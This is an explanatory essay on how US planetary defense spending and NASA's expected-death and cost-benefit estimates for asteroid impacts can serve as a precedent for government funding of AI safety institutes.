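# Planetary defense budgets as a precedent for funding the prevention of unlikely catastrophes

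## Planetary defense, AI safety institutes and the argument from precedent

Planetary defense means finding and tracking asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and, if necessary, deflecting them. In the United States, this work falls mainly to NASA, which began its main search programme in 1998. Although no impact in modern times has caused mass deaths, NASA was spending more than $160 million a year on planetary defense by the early 2020s, according to *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), the National Academies' ten-year plan for planetary science.

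Since 2023 several governments have also funded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. AI has not caused a catastrophe with mass deaths either, so advocates of government spending on AI safety can cite planetary defense as a precedent. The strength of that precedent depends partly on what asteroid impacts do, how often they happen and how much of this people have observed.

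### Near-Earth objects and the damage they do

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's orbit, usually within about 45 million kilometres (European Space Agency, *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!*, 2025). Nearly all known NEOs are asteroids, and asteroids also account for almost all the risk at the sizes that matter most here.

The damage an asteroid does depends largely on its size, and Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, described the thresholds. Stony objects smaller than about 50 to 100 metres slow down and break up high in the atmosphere, so little of the blast reaches the ground. Objects between about 50 and 150 metres mostly explode in the air, low enough to wreck what is below. Larger ones dig craters, and at 300 metres the area of severe damage is as big as a US state or a small European country. Somewhere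 above one kilometre, the main danger becomes that the impact throws so much dust into the stratosphere that crops fail and people starve worldwide.

The *TTX5 reference sheet*, a handout for a 2024 exercise about an invented asteroid, gives round figures for each size:

| Diameter | Damage | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Average years between impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Major airburst | 1 | 100 |
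| 50 m | Local devastation | 10 | 1,000 |
| 140 m | Regional devastation | 300 | 20,000 |
| 300 m | Continental devastation | 2,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 km | Possible global catastrophe | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100,000,000 | 100 million |

"Local" here means an area the size of a metropolitan region, and "regional" means a state, a province or a smaller country. These definitions come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021), a White House document on what to do if astronomers find an object on a collision course with Earth. The report's thresholds for considering a space mission depend on both the object's size and its location: 50 metres over a populated part of the United States, 140 metres over North America, or 300 metres anywhere in the world.

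The size at which an asteroid impact would cause a global catastrophe is uncertain. Morrison put the nominal threshold near 2 kilometres, while *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, put it at 2 to 3 kilometres and added that the minimum size was still unknown. Estimates of how often asteroids hit Earth are rough too. For objects of 140 metres or more, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, generated five million artificial objects from a model of the real population and simulated their orbits for 150 years. Three hit Earth, or about 4 in a billion per object per year. Multiplying that rate by an estimated 22,800 real objects gives about 9 impacts per 100,000 years, or one every 11,000 years. One hit more or fewer in the simulation would have changed the result to 12 or 6.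 Two other recent studies in their comparison estimated 4 per 100,000 years, or one every 25,000. At the higher rate, a person who lives 71 years, the world average, has a chance of roughly 1 in 150 of being alive when such an object hits Earth.

Survey completeness, the share of objects above a given size that astronomers have found and tracked, falls sharply as size decreases. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids larger than one kilometre, with about 50 still to find, so that survey is about 95 percent complete. Above 140 metres, it lists 11,373 known asteroids and an estimated 14,000 still to find, or about 45 percent completeness. For objects above 50 metres, which are large enough to destroy the centre of a city, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense*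 (2023) put the population above 230,000 and the share found below 8 percent. The National Academies estimated the same population at 100,000 or more, so the total is also uncertain.

### Tunguska, Jupiter and Chelyabinsk

On 30 June 1908 an object 40 to 80 metres across exploded in the air near the Tunguska river in Siberia. It released between 3 and 20 megatons of energy and scorched and knocked down trees across 2,000 square kilometres. In *Tunguska*, the historian Andy Bruno writes that it was probably the largest impact in recorded history, and that few people were injured and fewer died, most of them Evenki, an Indigenous people of the region. Older accounts put the toll at one death or none. *Tunguska eyewitness accounts, injuries, and casualties* (2019) places at least 30 people in or near the area of fallen trees and concludes that the explosion killed at least three of them, at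 once or later. That count is a minimum because the surviving testimony has gaps and contradictions.

The death toll was low because of where the airburst occurred. The National Research Council estimated that an airburst of the same magnitude over New York City might have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The second event came in July 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strike Jupiter. Scientists used the observations to work out some of the effects of impacts larger than Tunguska, and seeing a planet hit repeatedly made it harder to think that collisions had ended with the dinosaurs. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the comet also raised public awareness and encouraged Congress to back a search for kilometre-sized objects.

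On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres across came in over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk at 19 kilometres a second. No telescope had detected it. It broke up between 45 and 25 kilometres above the ground and released the equivalent of 440,000 to 500,000 tons of TNT, the largest airburst since Tunguska. *Chelyabinsk airburst, damage assessment, meteorite recovery, and characterization* (2013) describes the area below as home to more than a million people. The shock wave broke windows across the region, and researchers visited 50 villages over the following month to map the damage, according to Scientific American's *Chelyabinsk Eyewitnesses Help Scientists Resolve Meteor Mysteries*. Nobody died, but *Study of injuries from the Chelyabinsk airburst event* reports that more than a thousand people sought help at hospitals, and the National Academies put the number of injured above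 1,600.

Eight years before Chelyabinsk, Morrison had expected the atmosphere to give good protection against objects well over 20 metres across. The Chelyabinsk object was only 20 metres across, but it injured roughly as many people as a serious earthquake in a town would.

Asteroids have therefore hurt people, but no impact in modern times has killed people in large numbers. Some sources have made broader claims. *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth*, a 1990 position paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, stated that no human in recorded history had died in an impact, and Morrison wrote in 2005 that no asteroid had ever struck a populated area. Governments could still point to a much older disaster. About 66 million years ago, an object some 10 kilometres wide struck what is now the Yucatán peninsula in Mexico, and most scientists hold it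 responsible for the extinction of the dinosaurs.

### Expected deaths per year

Since the record of modern deaths is almost empty, people who assess the hazard use a different quantity. Expected deaths per year are the probability of each kind of event in a year times the deaths it would cause, added up over all the kinds. If event 1 has yearly probability p₁ and kills d₁ people, and so on, the total is p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …

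A hypothetical country faces two hazards. A river flood has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year and would kill 50 people, so it contributes 0.5 expected deaths a year. The country's ten large dams together have a 1 in a million chance of a failure in any year, and a failure would kill 20 million people, which contributes another 20. The total is 20.5 expected deaths a year, nearly all from an event that nobody there has seen. A century of records would most likely include one flood or none, and would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a dam failure. An average based on those records would probably be too low by a factor of forty or more.

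Now suppose that inspectors examine nine of the ten dams and find them sound. The dams' contribution drops from 20 to 2, and the total from 20.5 to 2.5. The 2 from the unexamined dam corresponds to what asteroid researchers call residual risk, the expected deaths from objects not yet found. Without repairing any dams, the inspectors lowered the estimate by learning which ones were sound. An asteroid survey lowers the estimate in the same way, because an object whose known orbit misses Earth is removed from the sum.

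Morrison put an individual's annual chance of dying in an impact at about one in a million, but warned that this does not mean one person in a million dies this way each year. The toll is zero in almost every year but could exceed a billion in a very rare one. He thought the average meant little to most people and that society mainly needs to know when and where the next object will hit. The average still allows a government to compare asteroids with hazards that kill a few people every year.

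### Mandates and appropriations

The United States Congress makes two separate decisions before an agency can carry out a programme like this. It passes a mandate, which legally instructs the agency to do something but supplies no money, and an appropriation, which lets the agency spend.

A government can order planetary defense for years without funding it adequately. In 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which gave NASA 15 years to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger. According to the National Academies, Congress did not provide enough money to meet the 2020 deadline. By 2021 astronomers had found about a third of these objects. A precedent for funding prevention therefore has to rest on appropriations rather than mandates.

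### AI safety institutes and the argument from precedent

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United States and Britain announced the first two in November 2023. The US Department of Commerce announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory. The British government launched its own the next day at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and other countries followed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The founders of both institutes spoke of serious possible harms from the most advanced models, but they had no agreed estimate of the probability or death toll.

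The argument from precedent moves from the first programme to the second:

1. The United States government spends public money on defending against asteroids.
2. No asteroid impact in modern times has caused mass deaths.
3. So, in the asteroid case, the government does not treat the lack of a past disaster as a sufficient reason to refuse funding.
4. A government should treat like cases alike, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
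5. AI has caused no disaster with mass deaths either.
6. So, unless there is a relevant difference, the lack of a past AI disaster is no sufficient reason to refuse funding for AI safety institutes.

The argument removes only one objection to funding the institutes. It does not establish whether AI is dangerous, whether the institutes would reduce the danger or how much they should cost, so someone who accepts all six steps could still vote against funding them.

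Step 3 can be defended with a comparison the National Research Council made in 2010: homeowners buy fire insurance although none of them expects a fire soon. Asteroid spending improves on ordinary insurance, since all the money goes towards preventing the loss. But the comparison also exposes the weak point of the argument. Fire insurance is a sensible purchase, and an insurer can price it, because many other houses have burned down, so even a homeowner who has never had a fire is relying on a record of past fires.

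The main reply to the argument is that the cases differ because asteroid risk had been quantified and AI risk had not. Astronomers could count objects in the sky, calculate how often such objects strike, estimate the blast from data on large nuclear explosions, and multiply. The result was used in place of a record of deaths, which did not exist. Early advocates already had a version of this estimate. When the AIAA called for a systematic search in 1990, two years before NASA's first comprehensive study of the hazard, it compared the average person's risk to that of an airplane trip. When the first AI safety institutes opened, there was no equivalent calculation for AI that specialists accepted.

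The estimate of asteroid risk was never very firm. Morrison listed the reasons the threshold for global catastrophe was uncertain, above all the question of how human civilization would respond. The National Research Council described the largest impacts as a "zero times infinity" problem, with a probability near zero and almost incalculable losses. The estimate did not determine the budget either. The Council wrote that how much to invest "requires a political, not a scientific, answer." The estimates did give officials a common starting point and a way to tell whether a proposed survey was reducing the risk.

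A cautious critic will use this reply to argue only that the asteroid programme is no evidence for the AI case, so the institutes need a justification of their own. That follows if asteroid spending was reasonable because the risk had an accepted figure. A bolder critic will say that governments should spend nothing on a hazard until it has an accepted figure. That requires the further premise that only such a figure can justify paying for prevention. The asteroid programme cannot support this premise, because the officials who funded the search always had an estimate to work from.

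## How expected deaths from asteroid impacts are calculated

Officials worked from an estimate produced by a model, and NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) sets out the calculation in full. NASA was then searching for asteroids larger than one kilometre, and it asked a team of astronomers and Defense Department specialists whether to search for smaller ones as well.

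The team applied the formula for expected deaths to one size class of asteroid at a time. For each class it needed the number of asteroids, a yearly impact rate and the deaths from an average impact. Later studies used the same procedure with different numbers.

### Counting asteroids that nobody has seen

Telescopes detect large asteroids far more easily than small ones, so a tally of discoveries leaves out most of the small ones. Astronomers correct the tally by estimating what fraction of asteroids a survey would detect. If a telescope's sensitivity and pointing record show that it would detect a tenth of the asteroids of a certain brightness, and it detected 50, then about 500 exist. Astronomers can also use repeat sightings to estimate how complete the catalogue is. If a survey records 100 large asteroids in a year and 90 of them were already in the catalogue, the catalogue was about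 90 percent complete when the year began. Some researchers have also estimated asteroid numbers from craters on the Moon, though in 2003 their figures for small asteroids were well below other estimates.

The NASA team fitted a single curve to the telescope-based estimates:

N(>D) = 942 × D^(−2.354)

Here D is a diameter in kilometres and N is the number of near-Earth asteroids with a larger diameter. The formula gives 942 asteroids above one kilometre and about 96,000 above 140 metres. About 21 percent of them have orbits that come within 7.5 million kilometres of Earth's orbit. Astronomers call these asteroids potentially hazardous, and the calculation includes only these.

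Astronomers estimate an asteroid's size from its brightness, but a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so they have to assume how much light an average asteroid reflects. Small technical choices can also change the estimated number of asteroids. In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, a second study for NASA, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) noticed that the public catalogue rounds each asteroid's brightness to a tenth of a magnitude, which had shifted the edges of the size classes in an earlier count. Correcting for the rounding lowered the estimated number of asteroids above one kilometre from 990 to 934. Astronomers already knew of 878, so the number still to find fell by half, from 112 to 56.

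### A worked example at 125 metres

Asteroids 112 to 141 metres in diameter, which average 125 metres, are an example of the full calculation, using the NASA team's inputs.

1. The class contains about 14,400 potentially hazardous asteroids.
2. Each has an average chance of 8.4 in a billion of hitting Earth in any year. Multiplied by 14,400, that gives 0.000121 impacts a year, or one about every 8,300 years.
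3. An asteroid of this size arrives with the energy of 122 megatons of TNT, explodes in the air and causes destruction out to about 35 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers 7.57 millionths of Earth's surface.
4. If the world's 6 billion people lived evenly spread over the planet, about 45,400 of them would be inside the circle.
5. Multiplying 45,400 deaths by 0.000121 impacts a year gives about 5.5 deaths a year.

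Step 4 works even though nobody lives on most of the planet. Only about one impact in three hits land, but land has about three times as many people per square kilometre as the planet as a whole, so the two effects cancel out.

The number of deaths varies widely around the average of 45,400. The team also moved the circle across a population map of the world and counted the people inside it at each position. In this size class, about 72 percent of impacts would kill nobody, about one in 12 would kill more than 100,000 people, and one in 60 would kill more than a million. Across all sizes, the team expected a land impact that kills anyone about once in 1,500 years, and one that kills more than 100,000 people about once in 9,700 years.

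The blast radius is one of the better-supported inputs because the explosion resembles that of a nuclear weapon, and governments have tested many nuclear weapons. The team allowed for a factor-of-two uncertainty in the energy needed to do a given amount of damage, which gives a range of 4.2 to 7.1 deaths a year for this class.

The chance of impact in step 2 is less certain than it looks. Stokes and colleagues calculated a chance of 1.66 in a billion per year for near-Earth asteroids in general. This agrees with the 2003 figure because potentially hazardous asteroids, which make up a fifth of the total, account for nearly all the impacts. A simulation by Nugent and colleagues gave a rate more than twice as high for asteroids of 140 metres or more, but that rate is based on only three simulated impacts.

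### Tsunamis and global catastrophes

An asteroid that lands in the ocean may cause a tsunami. The NASA team used a model by Chesley and Ward to estimate how high the waves would be, how far they would travel and how many people lived within their reach. Asteroids in the 125-metre class added about 7.5 people a year to the total. Those of 200 to 300 metres added the most, because smaller objects lose most of their energy in the air and larger ones hit less often.

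The team included everyone in the flooded area in its total of "casualties", as a stand-in for property damage, but did not expect them all to die. Most of the waves in the model were only a few metres high and went no more than a kilometre or so inland, so the team thought that many residents would escape in time. Based on past earthquake tsunamis, it suggested that perhaps a tenth of the people in the area would die.

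The largest asteroids would kill people worldwide wherever they landed, so for these the team assumed that each size class would kill a set share of the world's population. In its middle case, asteroids smaller than about 1.4 kilometres caused no deaths from global effects. The next class, averaging 1.6 kilometres, killed 10 percent of the world's population, and the share rose by ten percentage points with each larger class until it reached 90 percent at 10 kilometres.

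The 1.6-kilometre class had only about 36 potentially hazardous asteroids, and one would hit Earth about every 3.3 million years. But an impact would kill 10 percent of the world's 6 billion people, or 600 million, so the class contributed an average of about 184 deaths a year. That is more than thirty times the toll from land impacts by the 14,400 asteroids in the 125-metre class.

### The headline figure of 300 casualties

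Across asteroids of all sizes, the study's middle estimates were 61 deaths a year from blasts on land, 182 casualties from tsunamis and 1,011 deaths from global effects, or about 1,250 in total. Its headline figure is much lower, about 300 casualties a year, because it includes only the asteroids that astronomers would still not have found by 2008, after five more years of searching. Land impacts accounted for 17 percent of this residual risk, tsunamis for 53 percent and global effects for 30 percent.

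More than half of the headline figure therefore measures flooded property. Land impacts and global effects account for about 139 expected deaths a year. If one in ten of the tsunami casualties died, that would add about 16, for a total of around 155. Comparing the figure of 300 with deaths from other causes overstates the asteroid hazard by a factor of about two on the study's own assumptions.

The estimate of 300 casualties a year is in the middle of a wide range, from 81 under the team's most favourable assumptions to 1,105 under its least favourable.

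### Why finding asteroids lowers the estimate

In 2003 the NASA team expected astronomers to find about three-quarters of the 36 asteroids in the 1.6-kilometre class by 2008, leaving about 9 undiscovered. The expected deaths from the class would then fall from 184 a year to 45 without any change in the asteroids' courses.

As with the inspected dams, the estimate falls because of better knowledge. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis* (2010), a chapter of *Defending Planet Earth*, compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing a street, which doesn't change the traffic. A survey can also raise the estimate. If astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit, they would replace its probability of 8.4 in a billion with a number close to one, and expected deaths would rise sharply.

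A survey can lower the estimate of expected deaths without saving any lives. It saves lives only if a dangerous asteroid is on its way and the warning gives people time to deflect it or evacuate. Stokes and colleagues therefore treated the expected damage as an estimate, or an upper bound, of what a search could prevent.

Some of the hazard is also much harder to reduce by searching. The surveys running in 2003 would have left 99.6 percent of asteroids in the 125-metre class undiscovered five years later. Long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, are harder still, because astronomers usually spot them only months before they reach Earth's part of the solar system. The NASA team separately estimated the expected deaths from these comets at about 10 a year, less than one percent of the asteroid total before any search. The comets' share of the remaining risk grows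 as astronomers find more asteroids. The National Research Council expected that comets might make up most of it once surveys had found 90 percent of the objects above 140 metres.

### The estimates from 1992 to 2017

The earliest and simplest figure in this series dates from 1992, when Morrison led a report for NASA that proposed the first systematic search. Researchers then thought that an asteroid of 1.5 to 2 kilometres could cause a global catastrophe, that one hit about every million years and that it might kill a billion people or more. Dividing a billion deaths by a million years gives a thousand deaths a year, or an annual risk of roughly one in five or six million for each person then alive. The one-in-a-million risk that Morrison quoted in 2005 was roughly five or six times higher.

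By 2010 astronomers had found about 85 percent of the asteroids larger than one kilometre, and the National Research Council reported an estimate of 91 deaths a year from Alan Harris, a member of the 2003 team. Harris had also revised the 2003 calculation in three ways. He lowered the number of mid-sized asteroids, because newer surveys suggested that the smooth curve used in 2003 had too many, perhaps two or three times too many between 50 and 500 metres. He reduced the estimated deaths from tsunamis, which the 2003 study had counted inconsistently, and increased the estimated damage from airbursts. The Council cautioned that the reduction for tsunamis might not be justified.

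Stokes and colleagues simulated nearly 60 million impacts, each with a random location, speed, angle and composition. They projected that the asteroids still undiscovered in 2023 would cause about 180 casualties a year. Global effects accounted for 95 percent of the total, land impacts for about 5 percent, and tsunamis for almost none.

| Year of estimate | Expected toll per year | Asteroids included | Largest contribution |
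|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | About 1,000 deaths | All those large enough for a global catastrophe | Global effects |
| 2003 | About 1,250 casualties | All sizes, before any search | Global effects, 81% |
| 2003 | About 300 casualties | Those expected to be unfound in 2008 | Tsunamis, 53% |
| 2010 | 91 deaths | Those unfound in about 2009 | Global effects, about half |
| 2017 | About 180 casualties | Those expected to be unfound in 2023 | Global effects, 95% |

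The danger did not necessarily double when the estimate rose from 91 to 180. Astronomers found many more asteroids in those years, and the estimated number of mid-sized ones fell again. In the 2017 count, the size classes on either side of 125 metres were each expected to produce one impact every 46,000 to 81,000 years, compared with one every 8,300 years in 2003. At the 2003 figure of 45,400 deaths per impact, the newer rates would give 0.6 to 1 death a year for a class of that size instead of 5.5.

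The total is higher partly because of how the 2017 team treated large impacts. The team used the 2003 study's percentages of people killed, but drew at random between its low, middle and high cases for each simulated impact. As a result, some asteroids little more than a kilometre across cause deaths around the world in the 2017 model, whereas none of that size did in the middle case of 2003. Astronomers are more likely to have missed asteroids of this size than larger ones.

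The estimates are also not independent of one another. Harris worked on all three of the later ones, many of the 2017 team had served on the 2003 team, and both teams used the same table of deaths from global effects. The estimates agree on the order of magnitude, in the low hundreds or just under, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had used separate methods.

### Where judgement enters

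The estimate depends most on the assumed size at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe. The NASA team tested this by moving its table of death rates up and down by two size classes, a factor of four in energy. Expected deaths from the global effects of undiscovered asteroids were 3 a year with the higher threshold and 695 with the lower one. The lower threshold includes smaller asteroids, which are more numerous, and astronomers have found a smaller share of them, so the two effects multiply.

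There is little evidence to settle the question. The National Research Council noted that only a few groups had modelled the worldwide effects of impacts by objects a few kilometres across, apart from the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. There may be no sharp threshold, since the effects probably depend on the season and on whether the object hits land, sea or ice.

To be conservative, the 2003 team chose a threshold of about 1.5 kilometres instead of 2 to 3, and Harris kept it in 2010. The lower threshold biases the estimate of expected deaths upward, because an expected value should weigh the mild possibilities along with the severe ones. The random draws in the 2017 study come closer to doing this, although the range they draw from is still the 2003 team's judgement.

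Estimates of the tsunami hazard shrank as researchers learned more. In 1968 Van Dorn and colleagues used data from nuclear tests to argue that the waves from a large explosion would break far offshore, on the continental shelf. They wanted to show that such waves would be a poor weapon against submarines near the American coast. In 2003 the planetary scientist Jay Melosh applied their argument to asteroids and concluded that tsunamis from impacts would do little damage. Later calculations confirmed that the waves would break but found that some water would still run up the shore, and in 2010 the National Research Council regarded the matter as open.

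By 2017 researchers had found that an explosion in the air passes very little energy to the sea, and that only about one percent of the energy of an object hitting the water goes into the waves. Stokes and colleagues assumed 1.5 percent to be safe, ignored most of the coastal features that would protect people, and still estimated a death toll from these waves close to zero. The waves had accounted for more than half of the 2003 headline figure, and the estimate fell mostly for reasons unrelated to finding asteroids.

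Research on airbursts, by contrast, suggested a greater danger. Scientists had estimated the Tunguska explosion at 10 to 20 megatons by treating it like a nuclear bomb, which releases its energy at a single point. Mark Boslough and D. A. Crawford simulated an asteroid breaking up along its path and found that the blast keeps moving downwards, so 3 to 5 megatons might have been enough to flatten the forest. An object with that much energy would be smaller, and smaller objects are more common. According to the National Research Council, this would mean an explosion like Tunguska every few hundred years instead of about every 2,000, and objects only 30 metres across could be dangerous.

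The uncertainty is smallest for blasts on land, where there are tests to learn from. The 2003 team's high estimate was three times its low one for these blasts, more than six times for tsunamis, and nearly ten times for global effects, which accounted for most of the expected deaths.

### The 2010 table of comparisons and Boslough's dissent

The National Research Council put its estimate of 91 deaths a year in a table with other causes of death worldwide:

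| Cause | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3–7 |
| Asteroids | 91 |
| Earthquakes | 36,000 |
| Malaria | 1,000,000 |
| Traffic accidents | 1,200,000 |
| Air pollution | 2,000,000 |
| HIV/AIDS | 2,100,000 |
| Tobacco | 5,000,000 |

On these numbers, asteroids are a minor hazard, a little worse than sharks and hundreds of times less deadly than earthquakes. According to a note under the table, the figures are of different kinds. Those for sharks, earthquakes, traffic and HIV/AIDS project past deaths into the future. Those for malaria and tobacco depend on how doctors and statisticians assign causes of death, which makes individual cases less certain. The asteroid figure comes entirely from a model.

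An earlier draft of the table had another row, with a World Health Organization estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change. The steering committee removed it. Boslough (2010), who had served on the report's panel on deflecting asteroids and protecting people from them, objected in *Minority Opinion*, an appendix to the report. According to him, the committee said that a debate about climate change could distract from the subject and that the climate figure had no bearing on the asteroid threat. The committee gave another reason in a note under the table, that it did not think a reliable estimate was available.

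Boslough replied to the first reason that a report should not drop data to avoid political controversy. He replied to the second that climate change had more to do with asteroids than anything else in the table. About half of the 91 deaths came from impacts above the threshold for global catastrophe, and those impacts would kill people mainly by changing the climate. Asteroids and climate change were also the only two hazards in the draft that could strike abruptly, affect everyone on Earth whatever their habits, and cause a global catastrophe, and countries would have to cooperate to prevent either one.

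The committee's point about reliability is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table, because the committee printed an asteroid estimate that depended on a threshold its own report described as very crudely known. The worry about distraction is easier to understand, since the study was meant to advise Congress on asteroids, but it concerns how the comparison was presented, not whether it was sound.

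Boslough went further and argued that 91 was an upper bound. He wrote that the best estimate of the threshold for global catastrophe was 3 kilometres, and that astronomers had already found every near-Earth object above that size except long-period comets. The best estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe from an asteroid this century was therefore zero. Even with a cautious threshold of 1.5 kilometres, about 30 asteroids remained to be found, and the chance that one of them would hit before 2100 was 0.0005 percent. For climate change, he cited models presented at a scientific meeting in 2009, which gave a 2 percent chance of catastrophe this century if the threshold was 8°C of warming and more than 20 percent if it was 4°C. Using the cautious thresholds of 1.5 kilometres and 4°C, he concluded that a climate catastrophe was 40,000 times more likely than an asteroid catastrophe.

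His estimate of zero is too low because he treated the best estimate of the threshold as certain. A proper expected value would give some weight to the possibility that an asteroid of 2 kilometres, or even 1.5, could cause a global catastrophe. The claim that astronomers had found everything above 3 kilometres was also slightly optimistic, since Stokes and colleagues estimated in 2017 that one object of about that size might still be missing. Neither correction changes the ranking of the two hazards. His cautious case already assumed the low threshold, and asteroids were still tens of thousands of times less likely than climate change to cause a global catastrophe this century.

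## The cost-benefit case for searching for asteroids

Paying to reduce a small hazard can make sense if the remedy is cheap. The NASA team tested this in 2003 by comparing the cost of 28 possible search systems with the value of the deaths and damage each might prevent. It concluded that systems costing between $236 million and $397 million could cut the residual risk from about 300 casualties a year to fewer than 30, and that the benefits far exceeded the costs.

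### Putting a price on deaths and damage

To compare casualties with dollars, the team needed a value of a statistical life, the amount a government uses to value small reductions in many people's risk of death that add up to one death avoided. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $70 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The figure does not measure the worth of rescuing a particular person in danger.

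The team took an American value of $6.96 million in 2003 dollars, give or take $4.6 million, from research for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Because an asteroid could strike anywhere, the team also estimated a worldwide value. It assumed that willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, compared average incomes in the United States and the world, and got $1.6 million, give or take $1.1 million.

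The team estimated economic losses using an assumption from a 1995 paper by G. H. Canavan, that a large impact would interrupt economic output for 20 years. World output was then about $4,900 per person a year, so the loss was $98,000 for each casualty. The equivalent loss for the United States was $734,000. At the worldwide values, each casualty avoided was worth $1.698 million, and nearly all of that was the value of the life.

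### The two benefit formulas

A search can help in two ways. Astronomers may catalogue an asteroid years before it would hit, which leaves time to deflect it. Or they may first see it on its final approach, days or months ahead, when people can only leave the area. The team calculated a yearly benefit from each, one size class at a time:

- Warning benefit = W × C′ × hP
- Cataloguing benefit = C × (hP + hI)

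C is the share of asteroids in that size class already catalogued, and C′ is the share still missing, or 1 − C. W is the warning efficiency, the chance that the survey spots an uncatalogued asteroid as it approaches Earth. The yearly hazard to people, hP, is the expected casualties per year multiplied by $1.6 million. The yearly hazard to property, hI, is the same number of casualties multiplied by $98,000. Only the cataloguing formula includes hI, because evacuating a city before an impact can save its people but not its buildings.

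The 125-metre class accounts for about 13 casualties a year from blasts and tsunamis combined. Its hP is therefore $20.8 million and its hI about $1.3 million. Suppose a survey has catalogued half the class and would spot 60 percent of the rest on approach. The cataloguing benefit is 0.5 × $22.1 million, or $11 million a year, and the warning benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 × $20.8 million, or $6.2 million. When the catalogue reaches 90 percent, the cataloguing benefit rises to $19.9 million and the warning benefit falls to $1.2 million. Unlike the warning benefit, the cataloguing benefit continues after the telescope shuts down, because astronomers can calculate the orbits of known asteroids about a century ahead.

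Existing surveys would have found some asteroids anyway, so the team counted only the improvement over what those surveys would achieve. It used the 2003 performance of LINEAR, then the most productive survey, as the baseline for the whole period.

Under its lowest estimate of the hazard, the team calculated that a one-metre telescope in Hawaii would provide $98 million in benefits in its first year of operation, about $81 million of it from warnings. By the tenth year, cataloguing would provide $69.5 million and warnings $43.5 million. Most of the early benefit therefore depends on evacuation, and the team assumed that everyone in danger would get out if astronomers saw the asteroid coming. That is optimistic for a crowded region with a few days' notice. For the largest asteroids, evacuation would do little against worldwide crop failure. But this telescope did not need the warning benefit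 to pay for itself. Buying it and running it for the first two years cost about $22 million, and the cataloguing benefit over those two years came to $45 million.

### Deflection as a hidden assumption

Cataloguing asteroids does not stop them, so the lives saved depend on deflecting any that are on course for Earth. Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit Earth once every 10,000 years and kill 50,000 people on average, which is an average of five deaths a year. The chance of such an impact in the next century is about 1 in 100. In 99 cases out of 100, a complete search would find no impact coming and save nobody. In the other case, astronomers would find the asteroid, and a successful deflection would save 50,000 people. On average, that saves 500 lives a century, or five a year.

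A complete catalogue is therefore worth five lives a year by this method, provided that somebody stops the asteroid in that one case. The NASA team assumed that somebody would, writing that there would "presumably be many years, even decades" to deflect or break up an asteroid found on a collision course. It gave cataloguing full credit for the people and property saved.

A more complete formula would multiply the benefit of cataloguing by the chance that deflection works. If that chance is one half, half the benefit is lost, except the part that comes from evacuating people. In 2003 nobody had tried to change an asteroid's path. NASA first did so in 2022, with the DART mission.

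The team also left the cost of deflecting an asteroid out of its estimate. This omission matters much less, because governments would rarely have to pay for a deflection. A $5 billion mission needed once in 10,000 years would add an average of $500,000 a year. The average would be higher if governments kept a spacecraft ready or launched missions against asteroids that turned out to be harmless.

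### The 28 search systems

Sixteen of the systems used ground telescopes, nine used a space telescope and three used both. The team simulated each one searching an artificial population of asteroids, allowing for weather, moonlight and other conditions that make real surveys less productive. It then totaled each system's construction cost, ten years of operating costs and a reserve for overruns.

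These are some of the results for the middle estimate of the hazard. They leave out global effects, so they cover only blasts and tsunamis:

| System | Cost (millions of 2003 dollars) | Hazard removed after ten years | Net benefit per dollar after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 m telescope, Hawaii | 31.6 | 61% | $85 |
| One 4 m telescope, Hawaii | 94.0 | 68% | $29 |
| Three 4 m telescopes, Hawaii and Chile | 233.5 | 86% | $13 |
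| One 1 m telescope, low Earth orbit | 222.8 | 85% | $14 |
| One 1 m telescope, Venus-like orbit | 327.8 | 92% | $9 |
| One 1 m telescope in a Venus-like orbit and one 4 m on the ground | 416.8 | 94% | $7 |

The cheapest telescope has the highest return per dollar, but it leaves more than a third of the hazard in place. The return on the extra money is a better guide to whether to buy a larger system. Three large telescopes cost about $200 million more than the single small one, but on the team's assumptions their net benefit after ten years was about $340 million higher, so the extra spending was worthwhile.

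The team repeated the comparison for all twelve combinations of its hazard estimates (low, middle or high), values (worldwide or American) and global effects (included or excluded). In every middle and high case, all the systems had repaid their cost by the end of their first year. In a few of the low cases, they took one or two years longer.

The team recommended a search that would remove 90 percent of the risk from asteroids smaller than a kilometre by finding 90 percent of the potentially hazardous ones larger than 140 metres. Congress adopted the same size threshold in its 2005 mandate. Only the larger telescopes in Venus-like orbits could meet the goal within ten years. Three 4-metre ground-based telescopes would need about 15 years.

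### Recalculating the yearly benefit

Once complete, such a catalogue would prevent about 270 casualties a year. Preventing them is worth $458 million a year, at $1.698 million per casualty, which is more than any system in the recommended price range would cost over ten years.

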